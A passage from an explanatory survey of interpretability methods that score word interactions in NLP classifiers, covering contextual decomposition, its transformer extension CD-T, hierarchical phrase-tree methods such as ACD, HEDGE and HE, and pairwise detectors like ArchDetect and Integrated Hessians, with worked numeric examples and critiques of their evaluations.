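| not | −0.450 | 0.259 | −0.432 | −1.73 |
| good | 0.705 | −0.895 | 0.567 | 2.27 |
| not good | −0.191 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.75 |

"Good" keeps a positive score in a sentence where it ends up contributing to a negative verdict. To get the interaction, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

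interaction = score(not good) − score(not) − score(good) = −0.75 + 1.73 − 2.27 = −1.29

This is the usual four-term difference, since an empty phrase scores 0. Masking gives a similar result in this cell. If a masked word's input to the network is all zeros, the four logits are −0.75, −1.69, 2.43 and 0, and their interaction is −1.50.

### Which rule produces the interaction

The gap between −1.29 and −1.50 comes from the splitting rules, and other reasonable rules give different numbers. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes one alternative, used in a successor to CD called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD applies the activation function to the phrase's part alone, with no averaging. The table shows the effect of changing one rule at a time in the same cell.

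| Rule | "not" | "good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD as published | −1.73 | 2.27 | −1.29 |
| Input gate averaged over all orders, bias not always first | −1.73 | 2.18 | −1.20 |
| Final tanh split as in ACD | −1.69 | 2.43 | −1.50 |
| Joint product (−0.445) shared equally between the words | −2.45 | 1.69 | 0 |

The last row has a zero because, when every joint effect is split equally between the phrase and the remainder, the scores of two parts that make up the whole text must add up to the text's score, whatever the network does. The averaging rule for tanh and sigmoid already splits effects this way. When the text contains other words, one averaged activation function gives a pair half of its interaction with those words absent, minus half of its interaction with them present. If the two interactions are equal, the pair gets zero at that step.

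The interaction score in CD depends mainly on the decision to give every joint product to the remainder. This makes sense because β is supposed to hold only what the phrase does by itself. Murdoch and colleagues' other decisions are harder to defend. They add the bias first because they "saw improvements", and they leave the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results. Their experiments compare scores with sentiment labels and with a simpler model, so tuning the rules this way probably favours scores that look sensible to people over scores that describe the network.

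### Opposite sentiments and negation

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two sentiment classifiers. One was an LSTM with 87.2% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. The other had an error rate of 4.6% on Yelp reviews.

CD had no clear advantage on single words. The test compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order and learns one coefficient per word. On SST, the correlation was 0.76 for CD and 0.72 for integrated gradients, an additive method that accumulates the model's gradients between a blank text and the real one. On Yelp, an older LSTM method called cell decomposition did slightly better than CD, with 0.56 against 0.52.

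The difference showed up in phrases with mixed sentiment. From the Yelp data, Murdoch and colleagues collected strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment, like "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". The score distributions for positive and negative subphrases were clearly separate with CD but nearly identical with every other method.

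They then looked for SST reviews in which a phrase making up between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the full review. One such review says it is "easy to love" an actress, then complains about her choice of roles. They used the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to measure how well a method separated positive phrases from negative ones. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1.

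| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases. Both tests assume that a phrase's score should match the sentiment of the phrase alone. Leave-one-out measures a word's effect within its sentence by replacing the word with a vector of zeros and recording the change. If "favorite" makes "used to be my favorite" more negative, then a negative leave-one-out score for "favorite" is correct.

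Murdoch and colleagues used the interaction score to test negation. They searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, from a list of eleven such as "not", "lacks" and "never", followed by a part with clear sentiment. "Isn't a bad film" should have a positive interaction and "isn't very interesting" a negative one. The CD interactions of the positive and negative groups were clearly separate and lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases, whereas their leave-one-out interactions overlapped around zero. These results show that the LSTM combines a negation with the words that follow rather than just adding their separate effects, at least in sentences it trained on. The paper plots the results but gives no error rate, so it's hard to tell how often CD would miss a negation.

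CD also provides the vector β from which it computes the score, and the network should process phrases with similar vectors in similar ways. Murdoch and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word and each two-word interaction over the dataset, then listed nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" were "never dull", "n't drag", "never fails", "without sham" and "without missing", all negated complaints.

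### The same phrase in another sentence

An interaction score subtracts what each part contributes on its own. Jin and colleagues object that CD doesn't measure these separate contributions, because a phrase's score still changes with the words around it. They call the missing property context independence, which requires a phrase to have the same score in any sentence.

The one-unit cell shows that CD can fail by changing a phrase's score when only the other words' contributions have changed. In place of "not", consider a word with the opposite effect, perhaps "very", which leaves +0.5 in the cell state and adds +2 inside the input gate. The part of the cell state that comes from "good" is still 0.705, but the score of "good" falls from 2.27 to 1.81. This happens because the two-term formula also includes the remainder, which has risen from −0.895 to 0.664 and pushed tanh towards the flat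 end of its curve. ACD avoids this problem, but it divides each bias between phrase and remainder in proportion to their sizes, so the phrase's share still depends on the other words.

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many contexts. They define the importance of a phrase p as

φ(p) = E[s(p with sampled neighbours) − s(same text with p masked)]

Here s is the model's score for a class, and E is the average over words that could appear within N positions of the phrase. A small language model trained on the classifier's training data generates these words.

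Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies the formula directly. It draws K sets of neighbours, runs the model on each text with the phrase and with padding tokens in its place, and averages the K differences. Suppose the language model generates "not" and "very" equally often before "good". In the one-unit cell, adding "good" raises the logit by 0.93 after "not" and by 1.83 after "very", so the SOC score of "good" is the average, 1.38, in both sentences.

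Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) does the averaging inside the network. It runs the model on the sampled texts and records the total input v to each activation function. Then it splits the activation with

β′ = average over samples of [σ(v) − σ(v − β)]

where σ is the activation function. SCD treats the products in an LSTM in the same way, so the joint effects of the phrase and its sampled neighbours now go to the phrase. CD gave them all to the remainder.

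Jin and colleagues tested both methods on one-layer LSTMs and BERT, with K = 20 and N = 10. For SST, they compared phrase scores with the human labels. For TACRED, a dataset in which the model names the relation between two entities in a sentence, they compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. The table gives the correlations. Input occlusion masks the phrase in its original context. Direct Feed runs the model on the phrase alone. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines integrated gradients with SHAP.

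| Method | SST phrases, LSTM | SST phrases, BERT | TACRED words, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Input occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Direct Feed | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| GradSHAP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the LSTM, sampling helped only a little, and feeding the phrase to the model by itself worked about as well. The gains were large on BERT, but additive GradSHAP still matched SCD on SST phrases, and occlusion came close to both new methods on TACRED.

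Comparing scores with a linear model's coefficients also favours scores that don't depend on context. A linear model gives each word the same coefficient in every sentence, so a score that varies with the sentence can't match it perfectly. Jin and colleagues partly address this by averaging each method's scores for a word or phrase over all 2,210 SST test sentences. Averaging raised CD's phrase correlation on BERT only from 0.31 to 0.38, so CD's rules seem to suit BERT badly for some reason beyond varying contexts.

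Direct Feed can mislead because a model's response to an isolated fragment may have little to do with its response to the same words in a sentence. Correlations on a normal model don't reveal this weakness. Jin and colleagues exposed it by training an LSTM on the usual reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. The LSTM's accuracy on reviews was unchanged, but Direct Feed's word correlation fell to −0.38, while those of SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60.

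Context independence has a drawback too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a score averaged over contexts is in effect a global explanation, describing how the model usually treats a phrase. This is partly desirable when measuring an interaction, since the score of "fails" shouldn't already contain the effect of "never". But someone who wants to know why the model classified one particular review as positive gets a score averaged over many imaginary reviews. The independence is also incomplete, because words more than N positions away stay fixed.

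### Extending the split to transformers

BERT and today's LLMs are transformers, which process all tokens together and have no LSTM gates. Information moves between tokens through attention. Each attention head gives token i a set of weights αᵢⱼ, one for every token j, and outputs the weighted sum of their value vectors:

yᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all tokens j

In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) extended CD to transformers, calling the method CD-T. They split each value vector into a phrase part and a remainder, then applied the same attention weights to both. They could have split the weights too, but found that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

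This shortcut can hide interactions between phrases. Suppose a head gives "good" a weight of 0.8 normally but only 0.2 after "not", and the value of "good" is 2. CD-T credits "good" with 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the score of "good" already includes the effect of "not". In the LSTM cell, the similar effect of a closing gate went to the remainder and then appeared as an interaction. With fixed attention weights, the contributions of two phrases to a head's output add up, so a negation that works by redirecting attention leaves no interaction at that step. A later version of CD-T also passes the phrase's contribution through the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights.

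Between attention steps, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which apply a linear map, an activation function and another linear map to each token separately. The output of each linear map splits exactly into phrase and remainder parts, apart from the bias. For the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, CD-T uses the averaging formula from CD. If the phrase contributes 3 and the remainder −2, the output is 1, and the phrase gets ½[3 + (1 − 0)] = 2 while the remainder gets −1. This split shares joint effects equally. The first version of CD-T therefore has no step like CD's sorting of products, which produced most of the interaction in an LSTM.

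Layer normalization is the most awkward step to split between the phrase and the remainder. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector, which splits exactly, and divides by the standard deviation, which depends on both together. Hsu and colleagues give no formula for layer normalization and refer to earlier work for everything except attention. For SCD, Jin and colleagues didn't split the divisor when the phrase was below a certain length. They assumed that a short phrase hardly affects the divisor, and found that leaving it unsplit improved their results. They didn't split softmax functions either.

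Errors can also build up over many layers. If the phrase part and the remainder have opposite signs, both can grow very large while their sum stays small. To keep the numbers stable, Hsu and colleagues set one of the two to 0 and give the other the full sum. A phrase part of 5 and a remainder of −4 would become 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. Opposite signs are expected when one word negates another, so this fix may erase part of the effect that researchers studying negation want to measure.

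The published tests of CD-T on text don't settle how well it captures interactions. Hsu and colleagues list the highest-scoring phrases for a BERT sentiment model, such as "a beautiful madness" and "but lead nowhere", and all of them have the right sentiment. An additive method could also pass this test with many of the same phrases. In a second experiment, eleven graduate students with a background in machine learning saw explanations of two models and had to pick the more accurate one. One of the models had some of its weights randomly shuffled. The students did better with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, which gave results near chance. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD-T on sentiment and better on news topics, although it assigns scores only to single words.

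CD-T can also start from an internal component instead of a phrase. Hsu and colleagues used it this way to find a circuit in a BERT model that reads prostate cancer reports. A circuit is a small set of attention heads that accounts for much of a model's behaviour. Building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes, compared with 3 hours 37 minutes for path patching, an established method. The CD-T circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's performance with 30 heads, while the path patching circuit recovered 41.9% with only 18. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts CD-T to ordinary text without matched pairs of original and altered sentences.

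Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade several methods on five levels of evidence. Although Yu co-authored both CD and CD-T, they rate CD-T "partial" on four levels and "unaddressed" on the fifth, which requires that an explanation lead to a new prediction that outside experiments confirm. Their main concern is that attention heads describe the flow of a computation, and they see no clear evidence that doctors can consistently relate this to clinical reasons.

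### What a phrase score costs

According to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition takes about as much compute as one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model) and less than three times the memory. Measuring the interaction of two phrases takes three decompositions, one for each phrase and one for the whole. The masking formula takes four runs, so the two methods need similar compute for a single pair. SOC needs much more, because with 20 samples it takes 40 runs for each phrase, plus the compute the language model uses to propose neighbours.

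CD, SCD and CD-T need the model's weights, but SOC needs only the output score. With any of these methods, the analyst has to decide which phrases to score. A 40-word review contains 820 phrases of consecutive words, which is manageable, but most of them cross grammatical boundaries and mean little. ACD reduces the list by merging neighbouring words into a tree.

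## Building a tree of phrases

A phrase tree breaks one prediction into nested groups of words. Single words are at the bottom, the whole text is at the top, and every group has a score. For a 40-word review, a tree that joins two groups at a time reduces the 820 possible phrases to 79 groups, including the single words and the full review.

The tree also shows the order in which words combine. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) gives the toy example "not very good", in which "very" and "good" join into a strongly positive phrase and adding "not" then makes it negative. Since "not" and "very" could have joined first, every method needs a rule for choosing what to merge.

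### Growing phrases from single words

Singh and Murdoch's team developed ACD, which builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Score each word with a version of CD and put all the words in a queue.
2. Take every group in the queue that scores within a set margin of the highest, and add it to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, on the left or the right, and put the longer phrases in the queue. The priority of a longer phrase is its own score minus the score of the phrase it grew from.
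4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes every word.

A phrase has at most two extensions, and each needs only one CD score, so the procedure is cheap.

Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 3 an interaction score, but it includes the added word's own score. In the one-unit LSTM cell of the previous section, CD gave "not" −1.73, "good" 2.27 and "not good" −0.75. Extending "good" with "not" changes the score by −3.02, while extending "not" with "good" changes it by 0.98. Subtracting the added word's own score gives the interaction, which is −1.29 in both cases. ACD can therefore attach a word to a phrase just because the word's own score is high.

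The same problem arises when reading the finished tree. In a review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD gave "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" a negative one. The total became positive only when the two phrases joined. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between them, but a large positive score and a smaller negative one would add up to a positive total without any interaction.

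### Splitting the text at its weakest point

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which works from the top down and needs only the model's output probabilities. HEDGE starts with the whole text as a single span. At each step, it computes the interaction across every possible cut in every current span, makes the cut with the lowest interaction, and scores the two new spans. A text of n words is fully split into single words after n − 1 cuts.

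Suppose a cut would divide a span into a left part a and a right part b. The interaction across it is

φ(a, b) = Σ [s! (M − s − 2)! / (M − 1)!] · [f(S, a, b) − f(S, a) − f(S, b) + f(S)]

where f is the probability of the predicted class. The sum runs over every set S of neighbouring spans, s is the number of spans in S, and M is the number of neighbours plus two. This is the Shapley interaction index restricted to nearby spans. With one neighbour on each side, the four-term difference gets a weight of 1/3 when both neighbours are absent, 1/6 when only one particular neighbour is present, and 1/3 when both are present. Padding tokens replace all other words.

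The score of a span comes from running the model on that span alone, again with padding everywhere else:

ψ(span) = f(predicted class) − f(highest-scoring other class)

With two classes, this equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted class.

A text of n words has n − 1 possible cuts at the start and one fewer after each split. HEDGE therefore evaluates n(n − 1)/2 cuts if it recomputes them all at every step. Each evaluation uses up to 16 masked texts, one for every combination of the two parts and two neighbours, and each split adds two model runs to compute ψ. The total is at most 8n(n − 1) + 2(n − 1) runs, or 3,078 for a 20-word sentence. Storing the outputs avoids many of these runs because the same masked texts recur.

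### HEDGE on a five-word review

Take the review "Superb and moving, never dull", which a classifier rates as positive. In this invented example, the probability of "positive" is 0.50 for a fully masked text. Each word and pair then adds a fixed amount:

| Word or pair | Effect on f |
|---|---|
| superb | +0.20 |
| and | 0 |
| moving | +0.10 |
| never | −0.05 |
| dull | −0.25 |
| superb, moving | −0.08 |
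| and, moving | +0.02 |
| never, dull | +0.45 |

The full text scores 0.89. At the first step there are no neighbouring spans, so φ is a single four-term difference. For the cut after "superb", the left part alone scores 0.70 and the right part alone scores 0.77, so φ = 0.89 − 0.70 − 0.77 + 0.50 = −0.08. Because no group of three or more words has an effect of its own in this example, the neighbours don't change φ at later steps, and each value is the sum of the effects of the word pairs that the cut separates.

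| Step | φ for each possible cut | Cut made | Scores of the new spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb / and: −0.08; and / moving: −0.06; moving / never: 0; never / dull: 0.45 | superb / and | "superb" 0.40; "and moving never dull" 0.54 |
| 2 | and / moving: 0.02; moving / never: 0; never / dull: 0.45 | moving / never | "and moving" 0.24; "never dull" 0.30 |
| 3 | and / moving: 0.02; never / dull: 0.45 | and / moving | "and" 0; "moving" 0.20 |
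| 4 | never / dull: 0.45 | never / dull | "never" −0.10; "dull" −0.50 |

"Never dull" stays together until the last step, and the tree shows two negative words forming a positive phrase. Subtracting the word scores from the phrase score gives 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.90, which is twice the 0.45 interaction because ψ doubles every probability difference.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of structure in real models. For a positive review containing "never fails", HEDGE detected an interaction between the two words in BERT, which classified the review correctly, but not in an LSTM, which misclassified it.

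HEDGE's interaction formula could also guide merging from the bottom up, but Chen and colleagues report that this works less well than splitting. In "a waste of good performance", merging connected "waste" with "good" only at the top of the tree, while splitting kept "waste of good" as a phrase. They explain that the bottom of the tree has more spans and larger errors in the interaction scores, and that merging carries early errors upwards. One likely reason for the larger errors is that spans near the bottom are single words, so with one neighbour on each side, HEDGE tests a cut on texts with at most four words left unmasked.

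### Why the sign matters

The first cut in the example separated "superb" from "moving", although these words interact. Their interaction is negative because two words of praise partly overlap, and HEDGE cuts where φ is lowest rather than where it is closest to zero. If it used the absolute value of φ, it would first cut between "moving" and "never", where there is no interaction, and keep "superb and moving" as a phrase. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, criticize HEDGE for leaving out the absolute value, since this neglects words that reduce each other's contributions.

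In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested HEDGE on 2,048 logical functions of eleven yes-or-no variables, constructed so that the correct groups were known. Half of the functions joined the variables within each group by AND and then joined the groups by OR, and the other half did the reverse. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the groups in the AND-first functions and none in the OR-first functions. Two variables joined by OR have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so HEDGE separates them early.

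Zhang and colleagues' own trees recovered 96.6% and 98.9%. Their method merges neighbouring groups from the bottom up and measures an interaction as a difference of Shapley values:

B(a, b) = φ(a and b as one unit) − φ(a, with b removed) − φ(b, with a removed)

Here φ is the Shapley value rather than HEDGE's score. At each step, the method merges the neighbours with the highest ratio

r(a, b) = |B(a, b)| / (|B(a, b)| + |B(a, left neighbour)| + |B(b, right neighbour)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)|)

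The ratio is high for pairs whose interaction is large compared with their separate contributions and their interactions with other neighbours. Merging by the absolute size of SHAP's pairwise interaction instead recovered only about 61% of the groups in both halves of the test. The Shapley trees require heavy sampling, as Zhang and colleagues needed about 1,000 samples per Shapley value to get stable results.

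### Words that aren't neighbours

ACD, HEDGE and the Shapley trees can only group consecutive words. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this restriction doesn't suit transformers, in which attention can connect any two words directly. In an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, one sentence describes a buffet as "available" and the other describes a place that "has a" buffet. The model needs to connect "available" with "has a", but a tree of consecutive phrases can join them only in a span that includes every word between them.

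Zhang and colleagues checked whether they were missing such connections. During the first five merges on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, they compared the pair they chose with all pairs of non-neighbours. A more distant pair had a higher ratio in at most 3% of cases for BERT, but in up to 19% for an LSTM. The comparison favours neighbours, though, because the ratio for a distant pair has four interactions with neighbours in its denominator, compared with two for a neighbouring pair. Suppose both pairs have an interaction of 0.3, each word contributes 0.2, and every other interaction is 0.1. The neighbouring pair then gets 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and the distant pair 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. Related words are also often close together in SST-2, which consists of short film-review sentences.

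The 2023 paper by Ju's team introduces HE, which lets any two groups merge. It can turn any method A for scoring words into a tree. The interaction between groups g and h is the amount by which masking one changes the score of the other:

interaction(g, h) = |A(g) − A(g, with h masked)| + |A(h) − A(h, with g masked)|

HE merges the two groups with the largest interaction and repeats this until one group contains the whole text. If A is leave-one-out, both differences equal the four-term difference with the rest of the text in place. In this case, HE ranks pairs by the size of their OR interaction, so it avoids the nearly empty texts that HEDGE uses.

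This version evaluates (n − 1)² pairs, since each merge creates one new group to compare with the others. Ju and colleagues count three model runs per pair, or about half as many if the method reuses stored outputs. Without reuse, 20 words require 1,083 runs. With LIME as A, HE draws 2,000 masks once. It then scores g with h masked by refitting the regression on only the samples in which h was already hidden. The LIME version stops after ten layers to save computation.

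The groups are harder to display because their words can be scattered over the text, so HE's diagrams show only the new group at each step, with blanks between its words.

### Making trees faster with hyperbolic space

*PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also allows distant words to join, but it doesn't repeatedly run the model to compare groups. It maps the classifier's internal word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Trees fit well in this space because their number of branches can also grow exponentially.

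PE trains two mappings. One places texts near a point that represents their class, and the other arranges words so that their distances match a grammatical parse of the sentence. PE then gives each pair of words a score that falls when the pair contributes more to the prediction and rises with the distance between the words' meanings and with their depth in the parse. It builds the tree by repeatedly joining the pair with the lowest score, much like building a minimum spanning tree, the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points.

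On Yelp reviews, the average times per text were:

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| PE | 2.2 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 16.2 |
| HE with LIME | 20.4 |
| HEDGE | 70.3 |

PE is fast, but its tree reflects more than interactions. Its contribution term rewards words that are important together, whether or not they interact, so in a purely additive model it would favour joining the two most important words. The parse term also builds grammar into the tree. In the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", turning this term on brought "center" into a group that had previously contained a second "the". The new group looks more sensible, but this isn't evidence that the classifier combines the words this way.

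### Deletion and shuffling tests

Researchers usually test these methods with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They remove the highest-scoring words, typically 10% or 20% of the text, and measure the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the explanation identified words that had more influence on the prediction.

When Chen and colleagues deleted the top 20% of words from the long film reviews of IMDB, the drop for BERT was 0.411 with HEDGE and 0.355 with sampled Shapley values. On SST, it was 0.479 with HEDGE and 0.464 with leave-one-out. But this test used only the scores of single words at the bottom of the tree. Those scores come from ψ and would be the same if HEDGE had made all its cuts at random.

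Ju and colleagues used a test that can select whole groups of words, so the shape of the tree affects the result. They used BERT and averaged the results over two datasets (SST-2 and MNLI), two shares of the words (10% and 20%), and two ways of removing them (deletion and replacement with padding).

| Method | Builds a tree | Average drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HE with LIME | yes | 68.5 |
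| HE with leave-one-out | yes | 63.6 |
| LIME | no | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | yes | 54.7 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 52.5 |
| ACD | yes | 47.9 |

Plain LIME beat both older tree methods and came close to HE with leave-one-out, so the choice of scoring method matters at least as much as having a tree. HE still improved both methods it built on. Random merging helped only slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI, so having more groups to choose from doesn't explain the gain. A version of HE restricted to neighbouring groups did worse than the full method on both datasets, which is the best evidence here that distant words should be allowed to join. Ju and colleagues warn that AOPC tends to favour methods that work by erasing words.

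PE's results are harder to trust. Deleting 20% of the words in Rotten Tomatoes reviews gave a drop of 0.352 for PE, 0.195 for HE with LIME, 0.134 for HEDGE and 0.117 for HE with leave-one-out, but Chen, Li and colleagues computed PE's figure from word scores rather than the tree. On SST-2, whose sentences also come from Rotten Tomatoes, Ju and colleagues had measured 0.563 for HE with leave-one-out and 0.420 for leave-one-out without a tree. PE's winning score is therefore lower than an earlier result for one of the simplest methods on very similar text. Differences between the BERT models may account for some of the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish that PE is more accurate.

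Chen, Zheng and Ji designed the cohesion score to test phrases directly. They remove the highest-scoring phrase from the text, put its words back one by one at random positions, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. For an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD, so scattering the most important phrase lowered the probability by only a few percentage points. BERT was more sensitive, and HEDGE scored 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB.

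This score measures sensitivity to word order, which isn't the same as interaction. A model that ignores order could have a strong interaction between "never" and "dull" and still get a cohesion score of zero. The shuffle also moves more words when the phrase is longer. Scores vary between implementations too. When Zhang and colleagues reimplemented HEDGE, it scored 0.033 for BERT on SST-2, about a quarter of the original figure, and their own method scored 0.037.

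### What people got from the trees

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. For the sentiment task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two LSTMs, one of which had 25% of its weights randomly shuffled. The shuffling lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews, with each model right on one of them, so the students couldn't identify the better model by counting mistakes. They answered three such questions for each explanation method.

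Only ACD and CD did better than guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. Since CD gave the students scores without a tree, the experiment doesn't show that the tree helped them choose. The students also ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in a model, and ACD ranked significantly higher than all three alternatives on sentiment. This part used only correct predictions from the better model, so it couldn't show whether ACD also made people trust wrong predictions.

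In HEDGE's study, nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk guessed an LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews. For each method, they saw the highest-scoring word or phrase, up to five words long, and answered "positive", "negative" or "N/A". Their answers matched the model's prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. If each review counts once, HEDGE and LIME differ by only four reviews. The workers saw one phrase rather than a tree, so the study didn't test whether the nested structure helps people. Ju and colleagues ran no human study because they thought a reliable one would have to be larger than they could afford.

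### When interactions overlap

In any tree, two groups either share no words or one contains the other. Interactions don't have to follow this pattern. In "never dull or boring", "never" can interact with both "dull" and "boring", but once the tree has joined "never" and "dull", it can't also pair "never" with "boring". Allowing distant words to merge, as HE does, doesn't remove this limit.

The lost pair can make two different models look identical. Suppose "or" has no effect, the single-word effects are the same in both models, and only the following pairs interact:

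| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| never, dull | 4 | 4 |
| never, boring | 3 | 1 |
| dull, boring | 1 | 3 |

Both models produce a tree that joins "never" and "dull" before adding "boring". The last merge has an interaction of 4 in both, since 3 + 1 = 1 + 3, so the two trees have identical scores. Yet "never" strongly negates "boring" in model A and hardly does in model B. The trees don't show this difference because they record only the total for each merge, not which words produced it.

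Zhang and colleagues provide a partial warning with a second ratio, whose numerator contains the interactions with the left and right neighbours. A high value means that a merge has separated at least one of its words from a neighbour it also interacts with. The ratio doesn't cover interactions with more distant words.

A tree can also contain groups whose parts don't interact, because the algorithms keep merging or splitting even when the model is purely additive. To tell whether a group reflects an interaction, the reader has to compare its score with those of its parts. When interactions overlap, this comparison isn't enough, and the reader also has to measure the pairs separately.

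## Searching short texts for interacting words

A phrase tree puts each word on a single branch, so it can lose one of two interactions that share a word. The alternative is to score every pair or group of words separately and allow groups to overlap, which is computationally feasible for short texts. The methods differ mainly in how many groups they score and how they treat the other words while scoring a group.

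### Testing every pair in two contexts

ArchDetect is the part of Archipelago that finds interactions. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu presented both in *How does this interaction affect me?*. ArchDetect computes the four-term difference I for each pair of units twice, once with all other units kept and once with all of them hidden. It then squares the two values and averages them:

score(i, j) = ½ · [I(i, j; rest kept)² + I(i, j; rest hidden)²]

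In the three-word table for "Her acting never fails to impress", the interaction of "never" and "fails" is 9 with "impress" kept and 4 with it hidden, so the pair scores (81 + 16)/2 = 48.5. The other two pairs score 6.5 each. One of them, "never" and "impress", has an interaction of 2 with "fails" kept and −3 with it hidden. The values are squared before averaging so that opposite signs don't cancel. A plain average would be −0.5, which would make the two words look almost independent.

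The two contexts reveal different kinds of group. Suppose f is 1 when all of five particular words are present and 0 otherwise. Every pair among the five then has an interaction of 1 when the rest of the text is kept and 0 when it is hidden. If f is instead 1 when at least one of the five is present, the pairs interact only when the rest is hidden. Both contexts miss some interactions. For example, a classifier might call a review positive when it contains at least three of five words of praise. Hiding two of these words from the full text changes nothing, nor does adding two to the empty text, so ArchDetect gives every pair a score of 0 even though the five words interact.

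After scoring the pairs, ArchDetect takes the highest-scoring ones and merges any that share a unit. If "never" interacts with both "dull" and "boring", the three words form one group. Merging ensures that no word belongs to more than one group, but it hides which pairs produced each group. A chain of pairs can put most of a sentence into a single group even if no three of its words have a joint effect. The groups also depend on how many pairs the user chooses to merge.

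Archipelago then scores a group by computing f on the text with only that group's units kept and subtracting f for the empty text. The groups "never fails" and "impress" score 1 and 2. These scores add up to the total change of 3 because the two groups happen not to interact.

ArchDetect's formula requires 2(1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) queries for a text of n units. Each of the two contexts needs one starting text, n texts with one unit switched, and n(n − 1)/2 with two switched. A 20-word text therefore takes 422 queries, a 100-word text 10,102, and a 500-word text 250,502.

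### Using second derivatives instead of masks

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee published in 2021, measures pairs without masking any words. It extends integrated gradients from single words to pairs. A gradient shows how f responds to a small change in one input. A second derivative shows how that response changes when another input changes, so it is zero for two inputs that act separately. For i ≠ j, the score is

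Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here x is the input, x′ is a baseline such as a blank text, and α and β both run from 0 to 1. A text model represents each word as a vector of numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the terms for all the numbers in its vector.

The result is on a different scale from the four-term difference. For example, if f = x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the four-term difference is 1. The second derivative is also 1 everywhere, but the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ(1, 2) and Γ(2, 1) are each ¼. Each input also gets a score of ¼ for itself. The four scores add up to the total change of 1, as the method guarantees, but the two interaction scores account for only half of it, even though f is a pure interaction.

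Integrated Hessians requires access to the weights and a network with useful second derivatives. A network with ReLU activations is made of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. The method also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the text, where a word's vector might be 40% of the vector for "never". No word has that vector, so these inputs are at least as unlike the model's training data as a masked sentence is.

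### Fitting a score for every small group

Computing Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor scores exactly takes all 2ⁿ masks, so in practice analysts estimate them from a sample.

Regression is the natural way to estimate Faith-Shap scores. For each masked text, f(S) should be close to the sum of the scores of all groups inside S. A weighted least-squares fit finds the scores that best satisfy this condition across all the masked texts.

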